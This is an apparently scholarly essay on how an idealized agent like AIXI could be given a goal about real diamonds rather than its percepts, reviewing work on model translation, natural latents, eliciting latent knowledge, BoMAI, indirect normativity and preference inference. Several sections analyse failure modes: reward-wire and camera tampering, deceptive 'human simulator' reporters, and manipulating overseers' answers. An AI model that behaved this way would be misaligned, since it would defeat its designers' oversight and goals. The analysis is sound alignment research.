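Designers could narrow the search by describing what they want in more detail. In a diamond, each carbon atom is at the centre of a tetrahedron formed by its four neighbours. An agent could search its model for this pattern, which is much less likely to occur by accident than five related cells. But silicon crystals have the same geometry, so the description must also specify that each atom has six protons. A chemistry program running on a laptop in the agent's world may contain simulated atoms that fit this description too, so the designers must also exclude simulated diamonds. Each addition removes some wrong matches but also makes it more likely that nothing will match if the agent's physics differs from the designers'.

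Hibbard's agents rely on descriptions of this kind, which can include text, pictures, sounds, tables or formulas. The agent matches each description to something in its model and can revise the match as it learns more. If nothing fits, the agent either fails or keeps exploring until something does. Hibbard expects the method to work in the physical world because designers already know something about that world.

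In Hibbard's example with one hidden variable, a search for the right model succeeds. The two visible variables repeat a cycle of seven combinations. Hibbard wrote a short program that tries all 1,458 candidate models with three variables, one logical operation and two simple copying rules. Only two reproduce the cycle, and they differ only in the order of two inputs, which does not affect the result, so his description of the target has one clear match.

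The search is this decisive because it covers only the shortest rules. A slightly longer model could store the hidden variable as its opposite and predict the same cycle, and the description would still match exactly one variable. But an agent using this model would match its action to the opposite of the intended value, so it would miss the target whenever its estimate was right. This is the same problem as the inverted lamp, and only the preference for short rules excludes it here.

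### Translating a goal between corridors

De Blanc compares whole models instead of matching descriptions. Each model has finitely many hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state, and each state determines the probability of each sensor reading. To move a goal from an old model to a new one, he looks for a function $\phi$ that assigns each new state to an old state or divides it among several. Each new state receives the utility of the old states it corresponds to. A second function, which he writes as $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse, maps old states to new ones.

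The criterion for a good translation combines two ideas. Bisimulation, a concept from computer science, requires each model to be able to simulate the other. Start with a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another name for the relative entropy in the proof of Solomonoff's bound, measures how close. If $T^x$ contains a model's probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, $A$ contains its sensor probabilities, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models, the quantity to minimize is

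$$\sum_x\left[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\right]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description in words, because his printed formula multiplies matrices whose sizes don't fit.

His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. A computer search for the best translation gave this result:

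| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, the new middle cell corresponds about equally to the two old middle cells, and the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end. No one specified in the search which cells were the ends or what the goal was.

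With this method, the designers' small model could serve as the old model and each of AIXI's programs as the new one. The translation between them would then be a reading rule. De Blanc warns that the method is too slow for large models. Even in the corridor, his search got stuck in several inferior solutions, so he kept the best of ten runs. Unlimited computing power would remove both problems by finding the best translation according to the formula, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to trust the formula.

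The corridor is an easy test because the sensor shows when the agent is at the right end, so a goal about percepts would have worked equally well. Suppose the goal had been the third cell, which the sensor can't distinguish from the second. Using the same translation, the agent would assign a utility of 1 to the new cell 4 and about 0.5 to the new cell 3, so it would go to cell 4. In the old corridor, the third cell was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. Going to cell 4 is right if the designers meant the first description, but wrong if they meant the second.

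For other goals, the formula gives no answer. For example, a button might drop a diamond into one sealed box and a piece of glass into another. In a simple model, the two boxes behave identically, so a translation that swaps the diamond and the glass gets the same score as one that doesn't. De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models and not on the names of their states, which is sensible when nobody knows what the new states mean. Under that requirement, however, no amount of searching can break the tie.

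The formula also penalizes the loss of details that have little to do with the goal. A designer's model with only two states, "diamond" and "no diamond", can't preserve the position of every atom when a detailed program's states are translated into it and back, so every translation between the two scores badly. De Blanc leaves larger, structured models as an open problem and presents the method as an ad hoc first attempt.

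### Variables that any model must contain

A translation would be more trustworthy if some variables had to appear in every good model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when this is true. In its setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent uses latent variables to explain how $X_1$ and $X_2$ are connected, but Alice's may be quite different from Bob's. Alice wants a latent variable that Bob can calculate from his own, whatever his are.

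Two conditions matter:

- **Mediation:** once we know the latent variable, $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$, or the other way round.
- **Redundancy:** either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone is enough to determine the latent variable.

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is close to being one. We can work it out from any moderately large part of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the exact motions of the molecules in one part by studying those in a distant part.

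Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent with which Bob explains the connection, and that no other kind of latent has this guarantee. When the conditions hold exactly, the first half has a short proof. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Because Bob's latent mediates, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given its value, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. If $f_1(X_1)$ takes some value with probability $p$ given Bob's latent, then both quantities take that value with probability $p$ because they are always equal, and with probability $p^2$ because they are independent. So $p=p^2$, which means $p$ is 0 or 1, and Alice's latent has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

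For the second half, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because once he knows $X_1$, he can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally have used $X_2$, so Alice's latent must also be a function of $X_2$, which is the redundancy condition.

The conditions rarely hold exactly in practice, but the results also cover approximations. In one example, Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. At the start, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates between the two batches. The majority result is almost redundant, since both batches will have the same majority unless the coin is nearly fair. Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from one batch, so the other batch's majority is in real doubt for about 6% of possible coins.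 An exact calculation puts her average uncertainty about that majority at 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the majority by at most about 0.12 bits.

Natural latents improve on de Blanc's corridor example for goals that have to survive a change in physics. His agent had trouble keeping its temperature goal because the new theory had no atoms with which to define temperature. But if temperature is a natural latent over different parts of the gas, any later theory that predicts those parts equally well and explains the connection between them must contain enough information to calculate temperature.

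A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose a diamond is on the table with probability one half, and two cameras each report correctly whether it is there 90% of the time, with independent errors. The diamond's presence mediates between the reports, but one report still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Larger batches of reports would solve this, as with Carol's coin. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell point out that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

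Redundancy creates a more serious problem for a diamond maximizer, which Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss. AIXI's programs agree about percepts, so the obvious choice for $X_1$ and $X_2$ is two sets of the agent's own sensor readings, perhaps from a camera above the table and another beside it. Redundancy then means that either set alone determines the latent. If someone fakes a diamond so well that both cameras deliver the same bits as they would for a real one, the latent also has the same value, so a goal defined by this latent is again a goal about percepts.

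The observables can be something other than sensor readings, and Wentworth and Lorell usually picture them as separate regions of space or time. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ were the two halves of the stone, the latent would concern the stone itself, and no photograph could affect it. But Alice and Bob would have to agree on what the two halves are and make the same predictions about them. AIXI's programs share no such definitions or predictions about anything behind the percepts, so we would first have to find the left half of the stone in each program, which is the ontology identification problem again.

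A related idea is to look for variables that many successful programs share. A variable that appears in one program might be an accident, but one that we can calculate from the states of thousands of very different programs seems more likely to correspond to something in the world. Whether this helps depends on which programs are included. Some programs store only the history and calculate each prediction from it. Any variable they share with the other programs must be a function of the history, for the same reason that Alice's latent had to be a function of $X_1$ when Bob used $X_1$ as his latent. If the designers exclude such programs, the shared variables can go beyond the percepts, but then the designers have chosen which programs to trust.

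There is evidence that trained neural networks often arrive at similar concepts. But their limited computing power creates pressure to use it efficiently, which AIXI does not face because its computing power is unlimited.

### Is carbon-14 carbon?

Even a perfect mapping can leave open what the designers wanted. AIXI-atomic's designers knew carbon only as a kind of atom with a certain weight and chemical behaviour. After the discovery of the nucleus, an agent with common sense would replace "carbon atom" with something like "nucleus with six protons, and its electrons". But most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, about 1% have seven, and a few, called carbon-14, have eight. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. An agent that learns this has to decide whether a crystal of carbon-14 is diamond.

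The old concept of carbon fits more than one new concept. Carbon-14 forms almost exactly the same bonds as ordinary carbon but weighs about a sixth more, so it would count as carbon under a mapping that preserves chemistry but not under one that preserves atomic weight.

De Blanc's formula would determine how much the agent values carbon-14 by the way it measures error, not by anything the designers thought about diamonds. Suppose the old model treats elements as unchangeable, and each step of the model lasts a year. A carbon-14 atom then has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of becoming nitrogen in each step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite whenever something can happen that the approximation treats as impossible. To avoid an infinite score, the translation would have to blur carbon and nitrogen slightly, so the agent might value carbon-14 at slightly less than the full amount or give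 nitrogen a little value.

Natural latents don't settle the question either. In a crystal of pure carbon-14, you can tell from either half that the material is carbon and that it is carbon-14. A natural latent over the two halves would contain both facts, and the designers would still have to decide whether the isotope mattered.

Jewellers can ignore carbon-14 because ordinary diamonds contain so little of it, but a diamond maximizer might not be able to. It could choose what to build out of all the matter it can reach, so a small difference in the definition of diamond could decide which crystals it makes. A similar question arises without any new physics for lonsdaleite, a rare form of carbon in which each atom also has four carbon neighbours. Its atoms are stacked differently, and mineralogists give it its own name. It fits Yudkowsky's definition of diamond, but he may or may not have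 meant to include it. Chemists count carbon-14 as carbon because they decided to define elements by the number of protons. It is likewise up to the people who set a goal to decide what it covers, and they may not have decided until someone asks.

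## Can an agent with unlimited computation learn the labels from people?

People learn the word "diamond" from one another without knowing how anyone else's brain represents diamonds. An agent might learn it the same way. In comments on Arbital, Paul Christiano argues that any serious proposal would work roughly like this, and that the ontology identification problem may be an artefact of the diamond example.

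The proposals Christiano takes seriously define an agent's behaviour directly in terms of what it perceives, so nobody has to write out a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. Even a formal theory of language learning would have to connect words to an initially unknown world through perceptions, because nobody could attach each noun by hand to part of a fixed ontology. If the agent's beliefs about physics later change, it can relearn a word by the same mechanism it first used. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to will change along with its beliefs about physics and help inform them. Six months and several discussions later, Christiano still considered this argument a serious concern, and he reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have had the same response independently.

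AIXI's predictive power strengthens this objection. Suppose a jeweller examines each stone the camera sees and types "diamond" or "not diamond", and the agent receives the typed letters as percepts. If some program computes the true probabilities of the pictures and the letters, Solomonoff's bound implies that the agent would learn to predict the jeweller's use of the word almost perfectly, without anyone having to look inside a program. Discovering new physics wouldn't make these predictions less accurate, as long as the jeweller kept using the word the same way.

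The most debatable premise of the argument about computing power is that nothing in AIXI's definition determines which reading rule is correct. The objection is also relevant to this premise, because the way people use words isn't part of that definition and could be the standard for choosing the rule.

Christiano seems right that designers don't need a fixed ontology to teach an agent a word. But the agent has learned to predict typed letters, which are percepts. An agent that tries to make the word "diamond" appear can type it, just as an agent that wants to see a diamond can hold a photograph in front of its camera. Christiano accepts that there seems to be a real problem with getting agents to care about things in the world, although he finds the diamond example a strange way to describe the problem.

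A method of learning from people would solve this problem if it gave the agent a correct reading rule. It could also avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal that needs no reading rule, or move the problem so that the designers have to identify something other than diamonds.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the answer

Christiano later worked on a version of the problem in which the agent does learn from people. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A trained model, the predictor, takes the video so far from the vault's camera and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to good videos. Some series of actions are too complicated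 for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

The predictor must have accounted for the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted the false picture. Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a second model, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They consider training it on scenes where a weak AI operates the vault, so that people can be confident of the right answers. The reporter is a reading rule for one program, learned from examples instead of supplied by the designers.

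Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's description of the scene into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

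| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes the diamond and sends the camera a false picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training scenes are like those in the first two rows. People can't correctly label scenes like the one in the third, because they don't know that anything is wrong.

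More computing power would help the designers find both reporters, but if the training answers are all correct, both fit them perfectly, and the designers can't use the answers to pick out the translator. If people make mistakes that a model of them can predict, the simulator has an advantage. For example, if people label 10,000 scenes and make 100 predictable mistakes, the simulator reproduces the mistakes without extra information, but the translator needs a list of exceptions, which takes about 800 bits. Under the universal prior, that list alone would reduce the translator's weight by a factor of about $2^{800}$. More labels of the same quality would lengthen the list and reduce the weight further.

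Length might favour the simulator even without mistakes. A translator has to map the predictor's model of the world to a person's, so it gets longer as the two models grow further apart. A simulator needs a model of human judgement, whose length doesn't depend on how the predictor works. AIXI adds to this difficulty because it uses many programs instead of one predictor. A translator would need instructions for every kind of program that has appreciable weight, but one simulator could work for all of them because they output predictions in the same format. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an announcement of a contest for solutions, similarly warns that a search for any mapping between the two models may find the human simulator.

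Designers could instead prefer the reporter that does less computation. The predictor has already computed what happened, so a translator might only have to look it up, while a simulator has to infer it again from the video. But Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also considers cases in which the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator. It also discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, which a simulator ignores. A dishonest reporter can pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. It picks at random from the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video, then answers as if that situation were real.

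Unlimited computing power could still help people give better answers. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a gap between what a trained model can come to understand and what people could understand through scientific inquiry with similar computing resources. Designers with far more computing power could continue the inquiry for much longer, so they would misjudge fewer scenes. That would narrow the difference between the two reporters, but the difference would remain where the evidence people study is itself fake.

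A direct translator would solve the problem for the vault, but the designers don't yet have a training method that reliably finds one. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find a single plausible counterexample. They don't claim the problem is impossible to solve, and some of the methods they reject might work in practice.

### The cause of the labelled pictures

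If the designers could read the agent's model of the world, they could define diamonds as the causes of pictures labelled "diamond". This sounds better than having the agent predict the labels, because the cause of a picture is in the world beyond the camera. According to Arbital, this approach requires a prior transparent enough for designers to find causes in the agent's hypotheses.

However, each picture and its label have a chain of causes. Light falls on a stone and enters the lens, the sensor produces a current, and the computer receives bits. The jeweller forms an opinion and types a word. Careful examples can rule out some candidates for what "diamond" means. Pictures of cut glass labelled "not diamond" rule out "something that sparkles", and pictures of photographs of diamonds with the same label rule out "something that looks like a diamond". But no honest label can rule out "something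 that the jeweller takes for a diamond", because that would require her to label a stone against her own judgement.

Rewards are ambiguous in the same way. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) find that an idealized agent learning about its goal from observations can never distinguish a message from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward because they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied by sending the reward, and no observation can refute this.

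AIXI can explain a reward of 1 for each diamond with two models, one distant and one nearby. In the distant model, the reward depends on whether there is a diamond on the table. In the nearby model, it depends on whether a signal arrives on a wire. Both models fit every reward that is given honestly. AIXI can test them by putting a voltage on the wire when the table is empty. Its reward is whatever arrives in its percept, so it receives a 1. The nearby model predicted this and the distant model ruled it out, so the test eliminates the distant model, which is the one the designers wanted.

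The designers could save the distant model by adding the condition that signals from tampering don't count towards the goal. The distant and nearby models would then predict the same percepts and differ only about what the agent should want. As with the programs P and Q, no observation could change their relative odds.

Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.5 per cycle in either model, while tampering earns 1 if the nearby model is right and 0 if the distant one is. The agent will tamper as soon as the nearby model has more than half the weight. If the nearby model is three bits shorter, it has 8/9 of the weight, so tampering has an expected value of about 0.89. The nearby model is probably shorter, because it only has to read a signal that the program already outputs, while the distant model also has to locate a diamond.

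Arbital describes another difficulty, which it credits to Christiano. An advanced agent might believe that superintelligences elsewhere simulate many agents exactly like it. If it can't tell whether it is one of them, the most probable cause of its labelled pictures may be a superintelligence that can choose what the pictures show. This resembles the worry about programs that contain other predictors, but here the danger is that the agent's goal will refer to something in the simulators' world.

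Defining diamonds as causes therefore moves the problem from finding diamonds to choosing the right cause. Designers can inspect a short chain of causes more easily than an arbitrary program, so this is progress if the agent's model has a readable causal structure, but AIXI's hypotheses don't have one.

### Keeping the goal inside a room

Designers could give an agent the goal of maximizing rewards, rather than trying to make it care about the distant state, and limit what it can do to get them. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) takes this approach with a variant of AIXI called BoMAI. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives the rewards. The agent tries to maximize only the rewards of the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. After that, nothing the agent does to the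 outside world can increase the rewards it has already received.

At the start of each episode, BoMAI selects its most probable model of the world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter treat this model as a black box, because it needn't contain any state of the world that people would recognize. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, with a probability that depends on how much the agent expects to learn from the episode and that falls towards zero over time. They prove that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among its hypotheses.

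The safety result also needs a prior that restricts how much information a program can store, and a formal assumption that has been tested empirically but not proved. Under these conditions, the agent eventually models its rewards as unaffected by changes to the outside world.

This design avoids ontology identification because the designers have to recognize the door in the real world, where they can see it, and not in the agent's model. But they have to give up the diamond maximizer. BoMAI could propose a better diamond press to the operator, who could then carry the plans outside. However, a plan that only looks good to the operator earns the same reward as one that works, so someone still has to judge the plan.

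### Letting a simulated person decide

The designers could hand this judgement to a person with unlimited time to think. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) develops an idea Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which designers specify a procedure for working out the goal instead of the goal itself. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the procedure begins with making a mathematical model of a single human brain and specifying an environment for it. In outline, the procedure has four steps.

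1. The designers record how a person responds to what she sees and hears, perhaps with measurements of her brain.
2. They use a prior that favours short programs to select a program that reproduces the recordings. This program defines how she would respond in other situations.
3. They describe a hypothetical room in which the simulated person has a vastly powerful computer and as much time as she wants. She can study, run experiments on the computer and consult simulated copies of herself.
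4. She eventually outputs a utility function, or a single number that already takes the agent's behaviour into account, and the agent acts to make the result as high as possible.

This procedure only requires the designers to understand the program's inputs and outputs, such as the picture in front of the person's eyes and the keys she presses. They don't have to write a reading rule for diamonds. Her idea of a diamond may be anywhere in the program, in any form, because she uses it herself. With enough time, she could examine AIXI's hypotheses one by one, write the function $d(q,z)$ for the important ones, and decide whether carbon-14 counts.

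She might even score the agent's actions directly, without assigning a value to each possible state of the world. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* leaves open whether maximizing a score for actions would satisfactorily replace maximizing a score for worlds.

Of these routes, this one makes the most use of unlimited computing power. It lets the designers simulate a thousand years of thought without having to anticipate the conclusions. But it works only if the selected program behaves like the person.

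Many programs fit any finite set of recordings but give different outputs for new inputs. One stores the recordings in a list and outputs zeros for any new input. A preference for short programs would probably rule out such a list if the recordings were long enough, but the shortest program needn't be a simulation of a brain. Describing an adult brain connection by connection might take $10^{14}$ bits or more, and a program that simulates the universe and then locates the brain could be shorter. Such a program would also model the laboratory that made the recordings. If the designers gave the program a view of a room that never existed, it might predict how the person would react, or it might predict the output of a broken recording device.

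Solomonoff's bound doesn't rule this out. It limits errors only on data that the true source goes on to produce, and the real person never enters the hypothetical room. The designers can test the program on recordings they kept back, which is an advantage over searching for diamonds in an unlabelled program, but they can't test it on the thousand years of deliberation. If the program contains other predictors with their own aims, its answer at the end of the deliberation would be an obvious one for them to falsify.

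Even a perfect simulation might not give the right answer. In a discussion of a rival proposal, *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a commenter likes that Christiano's design assumes less about the nature of ethics, but suggests that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, especially on the status games they take part in. If so, the design of the hypothetical room could affect the person's conclusions. She might also simulate the agent while she deliberates, and the agent might then choose its behaviour to influence her answer. She could refuse to run such simulations only if she recognized them.

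Christiano presents his proposal as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences. He doesn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. For ontology identification, the proposal changes the problem from finding a diamond inside every program to finding one program that is a faithful model of a person. This seems easier, because the designers can compare the program's output with the person's observed behaviour. But there is no guarantee that the simplest program to match the recordings will be a faithful model of the person.

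### Asking the programmers

A real, living person can answer questions, so the agent could ask whenever it was unsure what its goal referred to. Arbital recommends asking rather than averaging across all possible meanings.

Suppose the agent can make either 100 ordinary diamonds or 120 carbon-14 diamonds, and thinks it equally likely that the programmers want only ordinary ones or only carbon-14 ones. If it doesn't ask, its best choice is to make carbon-14 diamonds, which gives an expected 60 diamonds of the right kind. If it asks first, it can make 100 or 120 of the right kind, for an average of 110. An agent that is unsure of its goal therefore has a good reason to ask, as long as the time and resources spent asking reduce that average by less than 50.

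The agent must treat the answer as evidence of what the programmers already wanted. If the goal is whatever they say, the agent does better by persuading them to say "carbon-14", because it then gets 120 stones for certain. If the goal is instead what they already wanted, those 120 stones would again be worth only 60, because an answer that the agent manipulated is no evidence of what they wanted. Arbital proposes to make the target's identity a historical fact, which the agent can discover but can't change. Nobody has yet shown a general way to build this into an agent.

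The agent also has to know who the programmers are. The designers might define them by what the agent perceives, as whoever sends the text from a particular keyboard. The agent could then satisfy the definition by typing the answers itself, and it would have nobody to ask if the keyboard broke. If the designers instead define programmers as objects in the agent's model, the original problem returns. An agent that expects programmers to be made of fundamental carbon atoms won't find any programmers in a world of quantum fields.

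Arbital suggests describing the programmers as the agents that caused the AI's code. A search for this description in a readable model would find the programmers, but perhaps also their teachers, the company that hired them and anyone whose code they copied. Christiano replies that an agent can relearn what "programmer" means the same way it first learned the word. That should work for recognizing programmers in ordinary circumstances. But an agent that learns from its percepts could learn either "the people who wrote my code" or "whatever sends messages that look like theirs", and no honest message would distinguish the two.

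Asking questions therefore replaces the problem of identifying diamonds with that of identifying programmers. This may be worthwhile, since the designers can easily recognize themselves and have to identify only a few people. According to Arbital, programmers could probably also sometimes avoid the problem in practice, if they could read the changes in an agent's model fast enough or if the important parts of the model stayed the same. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Filan (2022) interviews Armstrong, an alignment researcher, about his work on carrying a learned concept over to a changed picture of the world.

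### Can behaviour reveal what people want?

An agent that had found the programmers might not need to question them if it could infer their wishes from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to do this by looking for a reward function that explains what a person does. But people make mistakes, so the agent has to infer a person's goals and her way of pursuing them at the same time.

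*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves that a person's behaviour isn't enough to separate their goals from their way of pursuing them. The paper represents a person's way of pursuing goals as a planner $p$, a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$. An explanation of the person's behaviour is any pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R)=\pi$. To exclude every difficulty of observation, the paper assumes that the agent already knows the person's complete policy and how the environment works.

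Take a person who runs a diamond press every morning and never in the afternoon. Each row of this table explains her behaviour perfectly.

| Her planner | Her reward function |
|---|---|
| Always picks the best action | Likes diamonds made in the morning, dislikes those made in the afternoon |
| Plans well but forgets the press after lunch | Likes diamonds made at any time |
| Always picks the worst action | Dislikes diamonds made in the morning, likes those made in the afternoon |
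| Follows this routine whatever the reward function | Likes and dislikes nothing |

The proof depends on the last row. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and returns the observed policy, so the policy rules out no reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong also cite an earlier result that, whatever policy an agent follows in this state of ignorance, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

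A preference for simple explanations helps in Solomonoff induction, but here it doesn't single out a person's real wishes. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward function reproduces the policy, so if the shortest program for the policy has 10,000 bits, no explanation can be much shorter. The last row needs only the policy and a brief instruction to ignore rewards, and the first and third need only the policy and a brief instruction to reward or penalize whatever it does, so all three are close to the minimum length. The second row must specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, which can't be determined from the policy alone, so Mindermann and Armstrong expect sensible explanations like this one to be longer. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward function hardly changes an explanation's length, so a person's exact opposite wishes are about as simple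 as her real ones.

The results about simplicity are not fully formal, because an explanation's length depends on the programming language it is written in. A language could be designed so that the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a reward function have short descriptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that no observation can provide. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally. An agent could use such assumptions if the designers supplied them, but more computing power wouldn't let it derive them. Indirect normativity also relies on the normative assumption that an agent should follow the conclusions a person reaches after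 long deliberation.

This result takes the states of the world as given and has the reward function refer to them directly, so it isn't about ontology. Even an agent that had identified every diamond would not know from behaviour alone whether the person wanted them. But the same reasoning applies to labels. If the jeweller calls a piece of zirconia a diamond, she may be mistaken about the stone or may use the word more broadly than chemists do, and the label fits both explanations.

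### How much would people have to say?

People could state their assumptions and preferences explicitly, but computing power can't remove the need for this communication. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) calculates how many messages people and AI systems need to reach agreement. There are $N$ agents, some of them human, and $M$ objectives, each of which gives every state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents may start with different beliefs about which state is true, and they exchange messages until their expected scores for each objective differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with a failure probability of at most $\delta$.

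For two fully rational agents with one objective, the number of messages that suffices is of the order of

$$D+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

where $D$ is the number of possible states. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a state, $D$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. At a billion messages per second, that many messages would take about 40 trillion years. Agents that start with the same prior don't have this cost. For them, an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a number of messages that doesn't depend on $D$ at all.

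This formula is an upper limit, so a cleverer exchange might need less. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, also proves lower limits. For any method of communication, there are objectives and starting beliefs for which the agents must exchange a number of bits proportional to at least

$$M N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

even if they have unlimited computing power. A million objectives therefore need about a million times as many bits as one. For methods in which each bit shifts the agents' beliefs by only a limited factor, and which first build a common prior in a particular way, the lower limit also grows with $D$. Nayebi concludes that designers should agree on a small set of objectives instead of trying to convey all human values.

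These bounds are for worst cases, since the proofs construct objectives and beliefs that are hard to reconcile. A single concept such as diamond might take far fewer messages. The bounds show that unlimited computing power doesn't always make up for information that people haven't communicated, but they don't show that an agent couldn't learn the concept from data it already has.

Like Mindermann and Armstrong, Nayebi does not address ontology. Nayebi's agents all share one list of states and know which state each entry refers to, so they disagree only about probabilities and expected scores. AIXI and its designers share a list of possible percepts, but not a list of the states that produce them.

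## What does the unlimited case show about systems with limited computing power?

Nobody will ever build AIXI, so its trouble with diamonds matters in practice only if machines that people can build share it. Chess is the usual example of how studying an impossible machine can help us understand possible ones. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a procedure that would play it perfectly, given enough time. The procedure follows every sequence of legal moves to the end of the game. Every game ends, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. The procedure then works backwards from the wins, draws and losses to find the best move.

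A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about $10^{120}$. Shannon wrote that a machine examining a million variations per second would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. (His figures imply about $10^{106}$ years.) Programmers knew from then on what perfect play would be, so the remaining problem was efficiency. It took another 47 years and many new ideas before a computer, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion in a match.

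Unbounded analysis means working out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before worrying about efficiency. Yudkowsky claims that nobody has a counterpart to Shannon's chess procedure for the diamond maximizer. A programmer with a hypercomputer could write the rest of the agent, but not the line that returns the number of diamonds. The corresponding line in Shannon's procedure checks whether a position is checkmate, which a beginner could write. Shannon chose chess partly because its rules sharply define both the moves and the goal.

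### Does the failure carry over?

Yudkowsky infers that if people can't solve a problem with infinite computing power, they can't solve it with less. Any program that solves the problem on a laptop would also solve it on an unlimited computer, which could leave its extra capacity unused.

This argument is valid, but it needs the premise that no known design works with unlimited computing power, and AIXI is only one design. Suppose a neural network of ordinary size developed a variable for diamonds, and its designers could find the variable and give the network a goal about it. The network would still have that goal if it were run on a hypercomputer. AIXI's failure therefore does not rule out that limited agents are different in kind and avoid the difficulty because of their limits.

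Shannon's chess paper gives an example of how limited computing power changes what a player represents. A perfect player needs only three values for a position: won, drawn or lost. A player who can't search to the end of the game needs a finer scale, based partly on concepts that a perfect player doesn't need, such as a weak pawn. Shannon suggests 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with half a point off for a weak pawn and a tenth of a point added for each available move.

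An agent that can't simulate every atom has a reason to represent a diamond with a single variable. People have similar limits, so the agent's concepts might resemble theirs. But the agent also saves memory by dropping whatever doesn't help it predict. If zirconia looks the same as diamond to its camera, one variable for "clear stone" predicts just as well as two. A program that simulated every atom would have kept the two materials apart, even if nobody could read the result. Limited computing power can make a concept easier to find, but it can also blur the distinction that the designers care about.

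The unlimited problem is also stricter in one respect. Yudkowsky asks for about as much diamond as any agent could physically make, while the designers of a real machine might be satisfied with a few genuine diamonds a day. Shannon pointed out a related mistake in Poe's argument that a person was hiding inside a famous chess automaton of Poe's time. Poe was right that there was a person inside, but he took the automaton's occasional losses as evidence because he assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that sometimes wins.

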